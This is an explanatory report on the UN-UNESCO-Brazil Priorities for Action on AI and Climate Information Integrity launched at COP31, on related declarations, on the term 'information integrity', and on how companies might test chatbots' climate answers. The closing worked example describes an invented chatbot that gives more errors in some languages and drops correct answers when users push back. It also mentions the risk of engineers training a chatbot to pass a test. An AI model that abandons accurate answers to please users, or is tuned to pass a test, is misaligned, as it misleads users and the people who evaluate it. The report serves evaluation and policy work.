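# The COP31 Priorities for Action on AI and Climate Information Integrity

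## The launch in Antalya and the bodies behind it

The Priorities for Action on AI and Climate Information Integrity (the Priorities) are a set of recommendations on artificial intelligence and public information about climate change. The Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change, a partnership that the United Nations, its agency UNESCO and the government of Brazil chair together, released them on Friday 13 November 2026 in Antalya, Türkiye, during the yearly UN climate conference. The Priorities aim to help people get reliable answers when they ask AI systems about the climate, and find out how AI itself affects the climate through its use of electricity, water and land. Charlotte Scaddan, the UN's senior adviser on the subject, summarized both aims as whether people can "rely on what they're told by AI and about it", in a UN News story that Global Issues ran as *COP31*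 (2026).

The co-chairs explained why they took up the two matters together. More people now turn to AI for climate information, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the UN General Assembly in 2025, has warned that "producing fluent text is easier than producing factual text". During climate disasters, AI-generated images and video can spread faster than official warnings. The public also has no data with which to judge the claims it hears about AI's climate impact. The Indian news agency IANS, in *COP31* (2026), follows the press release closely and describes "two sides of one AI information gap". It lists states, AI companies and other AI actors, advertisers, researchers, journalists and funders as having a role in addressing it.

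The title appears in two forms. UN News uses "on AI and Climate Information Integrity", as does Sustainability Online's *New initiative to assess integrity of AI for climate information launched* (2026), which announced the launch a day ahead. IANS uses "on AI for", possibly copied from the press release. The form with "and" is safer because it comes from the news service of one of the co-chairs. It also suits the contents better, because "for" would suggest a document about using AI to improve climate information, which leaves out the second aim.

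### What a COP adopts and what others launch there

The Conference of the Parties (COP) is the yearly meeting of the countries that have joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which states negotiate about the climate. The convention has 198 parties, according to UNFCCC's *UN Climate Change Quarterly Update*. COP30 met in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, and COP31 in Antalya from 9 to 20 November 2026.

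Government delegates spend most of that time on texts that all parties have to accept. They go through each draft line by line and put square brackets around words that not every country has agreed to. In *COP31 : les États s'engagent contre la désinformation climatique*, an account from Antalya for the French association QuotaClimat, Fabre (2026) explains that a bracketed passage may stay, change or disappear up to the last minute. The text that remains can become a conference decision. A few determined delegations can therefore hold back a phrase that most others want, and some were doing this in Antalya to the phrase "information integrity".

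Outside the negotiating rooms, a COP resembles a trade fair, where countries, UN agencies, companies and campaign groups run pavilions, hold panels and announce coalitions, funds and pledges. Fabre counted at least 28 events on information integrity between 9 and 18 November, compared with 13 during all of COP30. Announcements made this way don't need the consent of all 198 parties, so a few willing partners can write a text and publish it when it is ready, even while the negotiations are stalled. On 16 November, UN News reported new international initiatives on AI and green industrialization on the same day that negotiators remained deadlocked over finance, fossil fuels and adaptation (republished by Global Issues as *COP31 enters decisive week as climate talks face political test*, 2026).

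The Priorities belong to the pavilion side of COP31. The conference did not adopt them, and a country's presence in Antalya doesn't show whether it supports them. Even the members of the Global Initiative may not all stand behind the text, since IANS attributes it to the three co-chairs. The IANS headline includes the phrase "new global priorities", in which "global" describes the intended audience, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the world's governments had agreed on them.

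### How the Global Initiative came about

The UN's web page *Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change* presents the Initiative as a response to a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN member states adopted at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. In that commitment, member states encouraged UN bodies to work with governments and others to assess how misinformation (false or misleading content) and disinformation (such content spread with intent to deceive) affect the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. According to the research institute IISD, the idea for the Initiative first came up in discussions within the G20, the group of large economies. Brazil, the UN and UNESCO launched the Initiative on 19 November 2024, the last day of the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro. Chile, Denmark, France,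 Morocco, Sweden and the United Kingdom supported it from the start.

The Initiative's founders designed it around organised denial and delay, and AI was not their main concern. In their launch statements, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of disinformation, and Audrey Azoulay, then head of UNESCO, spoke of its spread on social media. The June 2025 concept note, the fullest account of how the partnership works, does not mention AI either (Brazilian Presidency's *Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change* (2025)). The Priorities extended the programme to chatbots and data centres.

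Brazil, UNESCO and the UN's Department of Global Communications wrote the concept note together. They co-chair the Steering Committee, which sets strategy and decides by consensus. The committee had first met in February 2025, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2025). The co-chairs planned to invite the UNFCCC, whichever country holds the G20 presidency, and other states chosen for regional diversity, climate ambition and how much they pay into the Initiative's fund. UNESCO hosts the secretariat.

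An Advisory Group gives technical advice and checks the methods and results of research that the Initiative funds. The concept note's list of invitees includes research networks such as the International Panel on the Information Environment, and multilateral bodies such as the WMO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments.

A country joins by agreeing to a list of principles, including respect for human rights and reliance on scientific consensus, especially the IPCC's reports. Members also publicly commit to making climate information integrity a key policy issue. "Information integrity" means, roughly, that people can get accurate, evidence-based information and speak freely. The term describes the whole information environment, not single statements.

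The Initiative does three kinds of work. It funds research into who produces and pays for climate disinformation, through a Global Fund that UNESCO administers. It supports communication campaigns on climate change, which in 2025 focused mainly on the run-up to COP30. It also conducts diplomacy, listed in the concept note under "Institutional Agenda", in which members try to get information integrity onto the agendas of international institutions, set goals there and propose common lines of action. The Priorities fit best under diplomacy, since the planners of that work envisaged a list of proposed actions for states and companies.

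The coalition's membership has grown slowly. Uruguay joined in July 2025. Shortly after COP30 the coalition had 14 countries, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *COP30 embeds information integrity in climate governance for first time*. In June 2026 the COP30 Presidency, the Brazilian team that ran the Belém conference, reported 15 member countries and ten funded projects. Fabre reports that Australia, which shared the presidency of COP31 with Türkiye, joined during the Antalya conference.

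The partnership also works through national chapters, each of which brings together organisations in one country. Brazil set up the first. According to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Information integrity at COP30, what's next to implement the Declaration?*, a civil society group told a meeting in December 2025 that the chapter had mobilised 131 organisations, which produced analyses and practical tools for the Brazilian government. The Initiative wants five national chapters by the end of 2026.

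### The Principles, the Declaration and the decision

The co-chairs say that the Priorities build on two earlier texts, the UN Global Principles for Information Integrity and the Belém Declaration. Coverage of the launch usually also mentions a third, the Mutirão decision. The three texts have different origins and are backed by different numbers of governments.

The UN Global Principles date from June 2024 and came out of Guterres's work on disinformation. They are non-binding proposals that cover all kinds of information, including climate. The UN describes their goal as an information ecosystem with "choice, freedom, privacy and safety for all". In a passage on trust and resilience, the Principles warn that states and others exploit the information ecosystem for strategic, political or financial gain, and that large technology companies hold significant power over it. The Global Initiative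 took the Principles as its framework from the beginning.

The Belém Declaration, formally the *Declaration on Information Integrity on Climate Change*, applies similar ideas to climate change, and governments have signed it. Members of the Initiative's Steering Committee drafted the text after discussions with the Advisory Group, and launched it at COP30 on 12 November 2025. Signatories commit to promoting accurate climate information in line with human rights law, including freedom of expression. They also commit to supporting a diverse media, cooperating internationally and protecting people who report on or research the climate. In the formal negotiations, they will support including information integrity in Action for Climate Empowerment (ACE), the UNFCCC track on climate education, public participation and access to information. The declaration also appeals to businesses, governments,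 civil society, academics and funders.

A government can sign without belonging to the Initiative. The text ends with three contact email addresses, at the UN, UNESCO and the Brazilian foreign ministry.

The Declaration doesn't mention AI either. In the most closely related clause, the signatories want governments to press technology companies to assess whether their "platform architecture" undermines climate information, and to give researchers access to data. A year later, the co-chairs asked much the same of AI companies.

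The Mutirão decision, a negotiated text, is the first decision in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* from Belém. Its number is 1/CMA.7, and its title begins "Global Mutirão" (*mutirão* is a Brazilian word for work that a community does together). It is usually called a COP decision, which is a slight simplification, because the CMA is the meeting of the parties to the Paris Agreement, held alongside the COP. UNFCCC's *Mutirão mondial* (2025), the official French version, shows that the Brazilian presidency put the draft forward itself, under an agenda item on the organisation of work. The US think tank C2ES calls the decision the key consensus political outcome of COP30 and says that the hardest arguments concerned trade, finance and how to respond to the level of ambition in national climate plans. Information integrity was a small part of the decision, but its inclusion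 mattered to the Initiative because no COP outcome decision had mentioned it before.

Some press accounts confuse the Declaration with the decision. Sustainability Online, for instance, reported that information integrity had entered a COP outcome decision for the first time, but named the Belém Declaration as that decision. The mistake is easy to make because both texts came out of the same conference, under Brazil's presidency, and contain the same unusual phrase. The Initiative had also used the word *mutirão* earlier in 2025 for a separate appeal for practical projects (COP30's *Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change launches Call to Action*).

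The Declaration does count as a result of COP30, as an outcome of the Action Agenda, the voluntary programme that runs beside the negotiations. A University of Edinburgh (2026) report on the conference describes the Action Agenda as a bottom-up approach to climate action. The COP30 Presidency's own summary lists the Mutirão decision, the Action Agenda and the Declaration as separate entries.

All the parties to the Paris Agreement adopted the Mutirão decision, but it contains little on information integrity. The Declaration is far more detailed but commits only the governments that signed it. India, for example, is a party to the Paris Agreement but was not among the Declaration's first endorsers, as Mongabay-India's *Tackling climate disinformation is on the COP30 agenda* (2025) noted.

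### How many governments have signed

Counts of the countries that signed the Declaration at its launch range from ten to 17, mostly because governments kept signing while the news went out. The press release, which survives as Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.)'s *Countries seal landmark declaration at COP30*, gave the count as ten "so far". Mongabay-India listed 12, with the Netherlands and Belgium at the end of an otherwise alphabetical list, which suggests that they were the latest to sign. The official text, dated 12 November 2025, adds Austria, for a total of 13. By the end of the conference 17 had signed, and the Initiative calls these the founding signatories. The best figure is 13 for the launch and 17 for COP30 as a whole.

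Three more countries soon endorsed the Declaration, bringing the total to 20, and Armenia became the 22nd on 11 December 2025. The European Union endorsed it in January 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU throws weight behind global pledge to combat climate disinformation*. The EU had already become the first party to include information integrity measures in its climate plan under the Paris Agreement. By June 2026, 26 countries and the EU had endorsed the Declaration.

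Sources differ by one on how many signatories the Declaration had in November 2026. IANS and Sustainability Online both report 29 countries plus the EU, or 30 in all. Fabre, writing on 18 November, reports that Colombia had just signed, bringing the total to 29. She probably counted only countries, and the Initiative had probably already included Colombia in its pre-launch figure. If so, both counts are right, but the one that includes the EU is more complete. Thirty signatories is about 15 percent of the 198 parties to the climate convention, and roughly twice the number of governments in the Global Initiative.

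## What "climate information integrity" means

*Multilateral Efforts on Information Integrity* (Yadav, Wanless and Lai, 2026) traces the term "information integrity" to computing. From the 1970s, information security specialists used it to mean that data in a closed system, such as a company's records, stayed accurate, consistent and reliable. A company can enforce this by controlling who changes a record. Governments and international organisations later applied the term to everything a population reads, hears and shares, which nobody controls in that way. They wanted a broader term than "disinformation", which had become politically charged. Brazil adopted the term early. *Why Do We Need to Discuss So-called "Information Integrity"?* (Santos, 2024) counts at least four cooperation agreements Brazil signed with other countries in 2023 that use it.

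The UN's first definition, in Guterres's policy brief *Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* (2023), stayed close to the computing sense. A year later the UN chose a much wider definition for the Global Principles. Neither the Global Initiative's concept note nor the Belém Declaration formally defines the term, but both describe the information people should have. The clearest wording is in *From Principles to Practice* (2025), an issue brief by the UN Department of Global Communications, one of the three bodies that wrote the concept note.

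| Text | Meaning of "information integrity" | What has the integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Policy brief, June 2023 | "the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information" | Information |
| UN Global Principles, June 2024 | "a pluralistic information space that champions human rights, peaceful societies and a sustainable future" | The information space |
| Concept note, June 2025 | No definition, but three ways to strengthen integrity: diverse media, access to science-based information, and reliable information in crises | The information environment |
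| Issue brief, September 2025 | An ecosystem in which everyone can get reliable and accurate information, take part in public life, make informed decisions and exercise their rights | The ecosystem |
| Belém Declaration, November 2025 | No definition, but people need "consistent, reliable, accurate and evidence-based information" | Sometimes information, sometimes the ecosystem |

Because the Declaration uses the term in two ways, a signatory could take it as a duty to keep statements about the climate accurate, or as a duty to keep the whole information environment healthy, with a free press and open data. The second reading has become the usual one. In June 2026, for example, the COP30 Presidency described an ecosystem in which everyone has access to reliable, evidence-based information. It also suits the Priorities better, because half of their subject is data about AI that companies have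 not published, which a duty to keep statements accurate would not cover.

### Integrity, accuracy and deception

Climate information integrity depends on whether people in general can find accurate statements about the climate, judge them and respond to them. This differs from accuracy, which is a property of a single statement. For example, "The planet has warmed by more than one degree since the late nineteenth century" is accurate whether or not anyone hears it.

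An information environment can therefore lack integrity even if every statement in it is true. The UN Department of Global Communications counts the decline of local journalism and curbs on press freedom among the risks, and criticizes the lack of public information about AI's resource needs and environmental effects. It also cites a worldwide survey in which 69 percent of people said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change. On average, respondents underestimated the share of their fellow citizens who would do so by 26 percentage points. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying, although lobbyists can exploit it by faking grassroots opposition to climate policy.

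Misinformation and disinformation are narrower concepts than information integrity, and the Initiative's co-chairs define them differently. Guterres defines disinformation as inaccurate information intended to deceive and do harm, and misinformation as inaccurate information shared in good faith. He notes that UNESCO calls false or misleading content disinformation if it can cause specific harm, whatever the motive. A careless rumour about a flood would be misinformation under Guterres's definition and disinformation under UNESCO's.

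Greenwashing means misleading the public by exaggerating what a company does to protect the environment or understating the harm it causes. It can consist entirely of true statements that create a false overall impression, as when an oil company advertises a solar farm that accounts for a tiny share of its budget. A company can also accept every finding of climate science and still greenwash. An AI company could be accused of greenwashing if it advertised the falling energy use of a single query while its total energy use soared.

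### The IPCC as the standard of reliability

The Initiative uses the IPCC as its reference point for words like "reliable" and "evidence-based". The UN's weather and environment agencies founded the panel in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. Every five to seven years, hundreds of unpaid scientists assess published studies for the panel, which does no research of its own. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, working with the scientists, who make sure it is consistent with the full report.

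The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change grades its findings by probability. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, and "very likely" means at least 90 percent. A few findings need no such qualifier. In 2021, for example, the panel called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

This procedure makes the reports a better yardstick than any single study, which may be mistaken or unrepresentative. It also makes them awkward for governments to disown, since their own delegates approved the summaries. Still, Fabre reports that Saudi Arabia and its allies tried to weaken the role of science in the texts being negotiated in Antalya. The phrase "best available science" comes from the Paris Agreement, whose parties are to cut emissions in line with it. "Available" implies that knowledge will improve, so by this standard information is reliable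 if it fits scientists' current assessment of the evidence, even if they later revise that assessment.

IPCC reports are an incomplete standard because they appear too slowly to help with a question about last week's storm, and the panel stays neutral on which policies governments should choose. They are also of little use for the second aim of the Priorities. The latest full volume on cutting emissions came out in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, so it does not cover the data centres that companies have since built for chatbots.

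### Four hard cases

A chart of global temperature that begins in 1998, a year that a strong El Niño made unusually hot, and stops in 2012 shows hardly any warming, even though every point on it is correct. The chart passes the 2023 test of accuracy. Guterres's general definition of disinformation requires inaccuracy, so it excludes the chart even if its maker meant to deceive. On climate, however, the United Nations brief covers "false or misleading content" that undercuts the agreed science, which includes the chart.

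The wider definitions shift attention to whether someone who sees the chart can easily find the full record and an explanation of it. *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, supports this approach, arguing that judging the accuracy of individual posts is misguided and that narratives matter more. But none of the UN or Initiative texts contains a test for "misleading". Every chart needs a start date, and a campaigner who shows only the Arctic, where warming is fastest, is also selecting data.

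A sincere forecast that proves wrong should not count as misinformation, because science depends on predictions that can fail. Suppose an oceanographer predicts, with good reasons, that the Arctic Ocean will lose its summer ice within ten years, and the ice remains. Her forecast seems to be misinformation if the term means inaccurate information that people share in good faith. The Declaration's term "evidence-based" gives a better result, since her forecast was reliable information if it followed from the evidence available at the time. The IPCC's grades make the same allowance, because an outcome graded "likely" may fail to occur up to a third of the time.

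The 2023 brief and the Declaration both include "consistency", which in computing means roughly that data stay the same over time. This counts against a forecaster who changes her mind, although good forecasters revise their predictions. The definitions also don't specify when a forecast expires. A newspaper that repeats a ten-year prediction of ice loss in year eleven misinforms its readers, but it is hard to say whether it does so in year eight, when the ice has barely shrunk.

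Nuclear power is a policy dispute that divides the signatories of the Belém Declaration. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, Germany closed its last ones in 2023, and both signed at the launch. Parts of the dispute are factual, and the claim that nuclear electricity causes as much carbon dioxide as coal is wrong by a wide margin. But people also have to weigh low emissions against cost, waste, accident risk and building time, and the IPCC can't make that judgment for them. The Global Principles protect both camps, because they include the right "to hold opinions without interference".

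The concept note is less consistent with this. In it, the Brazilian Presidency describes a new type of disinformation that seeks to delay action or discredit "evidence-based policies". Taken literally, that includes an opponent of nuclear power who tries to discredit a policy with evidence behind it, and a supporter who wants to delay wind farms until new reactors are ready. The passage is presumably about campaigns that use false or misleading claims, but the note never defines disinformation, so each side could use the passage to accuse the other.

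Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether humans are warming the planet, and it gives equal space to the scientific finding and to people who reject it. Each sentence may accurately report what people believe. The answer isn't disinformation, because nobody meant to deceive, and it is odd to speak of a chatbot's good faith. The newer term, "information integrity", works better here. As Poynter (2024) pointed out, it avoids the need to prove intent, which suits generative AI because its output is often wrong without any intent behind it. The answer falls short by the ecosystem definitions because it gives the user a false picture of the evidence.

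The UN wants a pluralistic information space, and its communications department lists "removing opposing views in public discourse" as a manipulation tactic. A developer could cite both in defence of the two paragraphs. The most sensible reading is that pluralism protects freedom of speech and the variety of sources, but doesn't require an answer to give every view equal weight. A good answer could then mention the dissent and explain how little evidence supports it.

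But this is an inference. In the Global Principles, the United Nations asks AI companies to train their systems on "reliable, inclusive information sources", and in this case the two adjectives conflict. The texts also don't specify how settled a finding has to be before balance becomes distortion. The IPCC's grades make this clear for human influence on the climate, but much less clear for a finding with only medium confidence.

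### Whether the term is too vague to act on

Critics of the term "information integrity" argue that people who use it mean different things by it, so they can't coordinate on it as a goal. Yadav and colleagues collected 48 documents from 2000 to early 2024 that mention the term. Only 30 defined it, using 36 different criteria, 20 of which appeared just once. Six documents explained what their criteria meant.

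Yadav and colleagues also argue that many definitions confuse the qualities of information with the benefits that should follow from it. They consider the Global Principles less clear than the 2023 brief because the newer wording puts accuracy and the full enjoyment of free expression into one sentence. If they are right, a promise to promote information integrity is not a commitment to anything specific. One initiative could demand tighter regulation of what the media publish while another defended the media against political restrictions, both in the name of integrity. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that no such conflict has arisen yet. They think the term can be fixed if its users separately define the qualities of information, the state of the environment and the desired outcomes.

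Coordination doesn't always require an agreed definition. Governments have run public health programmes for generations without agreeing on a definition of health, because they could agree on measures such as clean water. The Initiative and the UN have proposed equally concrete measures. The Declaration calls for researchers to have access to data, and the Global Principles include searchable libraries of adverts that show who paid and how much, and public results of independent audits of AI models. Outsiders can check whether a company has done these things. The UN's communications department has also published a table that grades information risks from very low to high, based on the source's influence, the content's spread and the likely harm, and matches each grade with a response.

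That table works for a campaign that spreads from account to account, but it works badly for a chatbot that gives a million people the same slanted answer in private, because there are no shares to count and no hostile actor to identify. Checking whether a company has published an assessment also doesn't show whether information integrity has improved, and without an agreed measure, the company can choose its own. Bot Populi's *UN Global Principles on Information Integrity* warns that the term will become a buzzword unless countries define what they want to achieve with it.

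A tighter definition would make reliable information easier to measure, but it would also be easier to enforce against people who disagree. Yadav and colleagues find the 2023 wording clearer, whereas Bot Populi prefers the 2024 wording, arguing that a narrow focus on accuracy could help states control what people may publish online.

### Whether it lets governments or companies police opinion

Anyone who promotes reliable information has to decide which information is reliable. Governments and large technology companies are best placed to make that decision, and both have interests of their own. The UN's policy brief contains much of the evidence that they abuse this power. In the four years before June 2023, states adopted or considered at least 70 laws to regulate digital platforms, and some of them silenced speech that international law protects. According to the UN, many states and politicians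 have used concerns about information integrity as a pretext to restrict reporting and target journalists and opponents.

The objection's last premise is that international declarations give such governments a respectable phrase to use. Grander language could make this worse. According to the Forum on Information and Democracy, Brazil's representative suggested at a meeting after COP30 that people might remember the conference as the "COP of truth". Yadav and colleagues caution policymakers against advocating for truth in this way, because it reduces information integrity to a fight against disinformation. They also doubt that governments should take the lead in countries with a recent history of authoritarian rule.

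Under the Global Principles, a restriction on expression must be exceptional, based in law, proportionate, and necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. Guterres writes in the brief that states may not add other grounds. Climate action is not one of the permitted grounds, so a government that wanted to ban climate denial would have to show that the ban was necessary for one that is, such as public health. That would be far harder to show for an opinion about the causes of warming than for a fake evacuation notice during a flood. The Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change also included free expression in three clauses of the Declaration, and according to IANS, the Priorities are based on human rights, transparency and accountability.

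Many of the recommendations concern systems such as advertising, data access and platform design. A company can change an algorithm that rewards outrage without judging individual posts. This answers only part of the objection, because the Global Principles also list reduced amplification, labelling and the loss of advertising income as responses to content that breaks a platform's rules and undermines human rights. People whose posts reach almost nobody can still write them, but that freedom loses much of its value, and they may never learn why so few people see their posts.

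Groups that defend free expression have supported the aim but worried about the safeguards. In *The UN Global Principles for Information Integrity* (2024), the human rights group Global Partners Digital welcomed the UN text's references to human rights law but regretted that the UN had dropped the 2023 brief's separate principle of respect for human rights. It also feared that the text would prove "toothless" without a way to hold anyone accountable.

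In May 2024, four officials who monitor free expression for the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the Organization of American States (OAS) and the African human rights commission issued a joint text, which the OSCE published as the *Joint Declaration on the Climate Crisis and Freedom of Expression*. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024) supported it. In the version that the OAS published, the four officials call access to information and transparency crucial for tackling the climate crisis. Such transparency does not require censorship. For example, the co-chairs of the Global Initiative ask AI companies to disclose their energy use, which would add facts to the debate without removing any opinions.

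The safeguards are weakest where companies make the decisions. Human rights law binds states, but the UN's principles for businesses are voluntary. A company that decides how its chatbot presents the case for nuclear power may influence more people than most censors do, and it doesn't have to show that its choice was necessary or proportionate. Bot Populi argues that measures that leave the largest platforms in charge tend to reinforce their power as gatekeepers. Independent auditors could check a chatbot's answers on settled science against the IPCC's reports, but they would have no comparable standard for contested policy questions.

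## What the Priorities ask, and of whom

The Priorities ask AI companies mainly to assess how their systems affect climate information integrity and to publish the findings. They also address states, advertisers, researchers, journalists and funders. The launch press release and the news stories based on it summarise the requests without quoting them, so the document itself may be more specific.

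News reports differ in how strongly they word the requests. In the UN News story that Global Issues republished, the co-chairs "call for" action by AI companies and urge states to act, while IANS describes what each group "can do". *Na COP31, Brasil, ONU e Unesco lançam regras para a inteligência artificial* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Revista Amazônia, uses "sugere" (suggests) for the requests to governments, though its headline announces "regras" (rules). "Rules" is too strong, since nobody at the launch described a duty. The coverage also doesn't mention a deadline, a template or a minimum company size.

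The table sets out the requests. The right-hand column is an interpretation, because the coverage contains no test of compliance.

| Group | Request at the launch | What would count as meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Assess how their systems affect climate information integrity and publish the findings | A public report that names the products tested, the method and all the results, including bad ones |
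| AI companies | Disclose energy use and carbon, water and land footprints | Yearly figures with a stated boundary |
| States | Integrate information integrity into national AI strategies and climate plans | A specific measure in each, with an agency in charge of it |
| Advertisers | Support transparency about where advertisements appear (in a separate charter) | Records that match spending to placements |
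| Funders | Invest in the information people use to understand and act on climate change | New money, for example for the Initiative's Global Fund |
| Researchers and journalists | No separate request in the coverage | Unclear |

IANS lists "AI actors" among the groups, a wider term than "AI companies". The OECD's definition includes anyone who plays an active part in building, deploying or running an AI system. The owner of a weather app that offers a chatbot built on another firm's model would therefore be an AI actor. It isn't clear who should assess such a product. The model's developer could reasonably test the model, and the app's owner could test the finished chatbot, because the owner's instructions and choice of sources can change the answers.

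A footprint is the energy, water or land a system uses, or the carbon emissions it causes, counted within a stated boundary. One company might count only the electricity its data centres use, while another might also count chip manufacturing. Readers can compare the two companies' figures only if both state their boundaries.

The detailed requests to advertisers come from a second document, the Charter for Climate Information Integrity in Advertising, which two campaign coalitions launched on the same day with the Initiative's support. The charter's backers want transparency, and an issue brief by the United Nations (2026) describes a demanding form of it, in which an advertiser can match its spending to the exact posts, feeds, creators and "AI outputs" that carried its advertisements. Some chatbots now carry advertising, so a company without such records could pay to appear beside a false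 answer about the climate and never find out.

Germany was the first to respond to the appeal to funders, with €2 million for the Global Fund. In the concept note, the Brazilian Presidency reserved 25 percent of the fund for climate communication by UN agencies rather than research.

The Priorities' requests to researchers and journalists can only be guessed at. A related report, the Partnership for Information and Democracy's *Strengthening Information Integrity on Climate Change and the Environment* (2026), calls for more research on environmental disinformation and for the protection of environmental journalists, at least 44 of whom were killed in the past decade. But these are mostly duties that governments owe to the two groups, rather than requests made of them. The Priorities may include a request that journalists scrutinise companies' claims about AI's footprint, which would fit the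 second aim.

### Two models for the assessment

An AI company that wanted to comply would have to work out for itself what an assessment involves. It could adapt two existing procedures, one voluntary and one set out in law.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out a process called human rights due diligence. A company looks for harm that it causes, contributes to or is linked to through its products. It acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action works and reports to the public. It should also consult the people at risk. If it can't deal with everything at once, it starts with the most severe harm, judged by how grave it is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. So a chatbot error that could kill someone, such as wrongly telling a user that a flood warning doesn't cover her street, comes before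 one that does almost no harm, such as getting the year of the IPCC's founding wrong.

The Guiding Principles fit some climate errors better than others. Human rights treaties protect people's freedom to seek and receive information, but they don't guarantee that the information is correct. The Partnership for Information and Democracy claims a "fundamental right to reliable, accurate, and accessible information". A company that doesn't accept this claim could treat the flood answer as a human rights matter without treating a misleading answer about sea level in 2100 as one.

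The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires a similar process of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. At least once a year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" arising from the design, functioning and use of their services, taking regional and linguistic differences into account. They must then reduce the risks, pay for a yearly independent audit, and publish the assessment and the audit report. They may remove confidential information from the published versions.

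The Act lists four groups of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors and people's wellbeing, and gender-based violence

Climate is not on the list, so a company would have to cover it under another heading. A fake evacuation notice would fall under public security, and a slanted answer about climate policy might fall under civic discourse.

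The Act already covers chatbots that are part of a designated service. In 2024 the Commission questioned Microsoft about the risks of generative AI in its search engine Bing, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether the platform X had properly assessed the risks of its built-in chatbot, Grok. Standalone chatbots are harder to cover because lawmakers wrote these duties for search engines and platforms that spread what their users post. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. At the start of 2026 the Commission was still examining whether to designate it. A designation limited to the search function could leave out answers that ChatGPT generates without searching the web.

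Experience with the Act suggests that publication alone isn't enough. When the largest platforms published their first assessments in late 2024, civil society groups complained that the companies described their safety measures at length but gave outsiders little data to check whether the measures worked. An assessment of climate answers could avoid this problem, because testers can count the errors.

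### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a chatbot called Larch, which gives 10 million answers about the climate each month in six languages. Larch, its figures and the error threshold are all invented.

The company first chooses to test the free version of the app with web search switched on, because that is what most people use, and records the exact version. It also lists effects that testing the answers would not reveal. For example, if Larch summarises news articles so well that readers stop visiting the newspapers, there may be fewer climate reporters to write new articles. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) devotes the first part of a background report on AI to this kind of disruption to the media's economic model. Under the wider definitions of information integrity, this effect belongs in the assessment even if every answer is right.

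Next, the testers collect questions. Some are about settled science, and their correct answers come from the IPCC's reports. For questions about immediate dangers such as floods and heatwaves, the testers rely on the national weather service or civil protection agency. Many questions should contain false assumptions that real users make, such as that warming stopped in 1998. The testers keep the questions secret from the engineers, who could otherwise train Larch to pass the test.

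Native speakers write the questions in each language, since a translated English question may not be like anything a person in Nairobi would ask. Testing on this scale is practical. UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models in 13 languages for a report they presented three days after the Priorities were launched, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026).

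The company must also define an error before it sees any answers. It decides that an answer contains a serious error if it would lead an ordinary reader to believe something that contradicts a finding the IPCC calls "very likely" or stronger. Giving equal space to the denial of human-caused warming would therefore count as an error.

For settled science, the company sets a limit of 2 percent serious errors. It wants a test that a chatbot at or above that limit would pass at most one time in 20. The smallest such test has 149 questions and allows no errors, since a chatbot with a 2 percent error rate would answer all of them correctly with probability 0.98^149, or about 4.9 percent. But this test is unfair to good chatbots, since one with a 1 percent error rate would pass only about 22 percent of the time.

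A larger sample makes the test fairer. With 1,000 questions, the company can allow up to 12 errors and remain just as strict, and a chatbot with a 1 percent error rate would pass about 79 percent of the time. The company asks Larch 1,000 questions in each language.

| Language | Serious errors in 1,000 answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | Pass |
| Spanish | 6 | Pass |
| Portuguese | 7 | Pass |
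| Turkish | 9 | Pass |
| Hindi | 15 | Fail, but close |
| Swahili | 38 | Clear fail |

The error rate across all 6,000 answers is 1.3 percent, and a company that published only this average could claim success. Swahili speakers would never learn that they get almost ten times as many errors as English speakers. The Hindi error rate of 1.5 percent is below the 2 percent limit, but a sample of 1,000 is too small to rule out a true rate above it.

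Testing six languages also makes a chatbot more likely to fail by chance. One with a true error rate of 1 percent in every language would fail in at least one of them about three times in four. With 2,500 questions per language and up to 38 errors allowed in each, it would pass in all six more than 95 percent of the time. The questions also have to differ in more than wording. Asking 250 questions in four slightly different wordings produces 1,000 answers but much less information than 1,000 separate questions would, because a chatbot that gets one wording wrong will probably get the others wrong too.

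The graders can also distort the result. If they marked one correct answer in 100 as an error, they would add about ten errors to each set of 1,000, which is most of the allowance. So two climate specialists grade each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. At five minutes per answer, grading 6,000 answers twice takes 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person, which a company with millions of users can afford.

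One threshold doesn't suit every question. Across all of Larch's climate answers, a 2 percent error rate would mean 200,000 seriously wrong answers a month. That rate may be tolerable for questions about the history of the atmosphere but not for questions about whether to evacuate. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one emergency answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, the company would need to test about 3,000 emergency questions and find no dangerously wrong answers. Choosing a threshold means judging how much harm is acceptable, and a company that does this alone, after seeing the results, can pick a figure that its product already meets.

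Testers should also measure Larch's sycophancy, meaning its tendency to shift toward what the user seems to believe, by disagreeing with it after it gives a correct answer. In English, Larch gives 996 answers without a serious error. If it abandons 120 of them when a tester objects, the company should report that 12 percent rate separately, because a low error rate on first answers does little to protect a user who already doubts the science and argues back.

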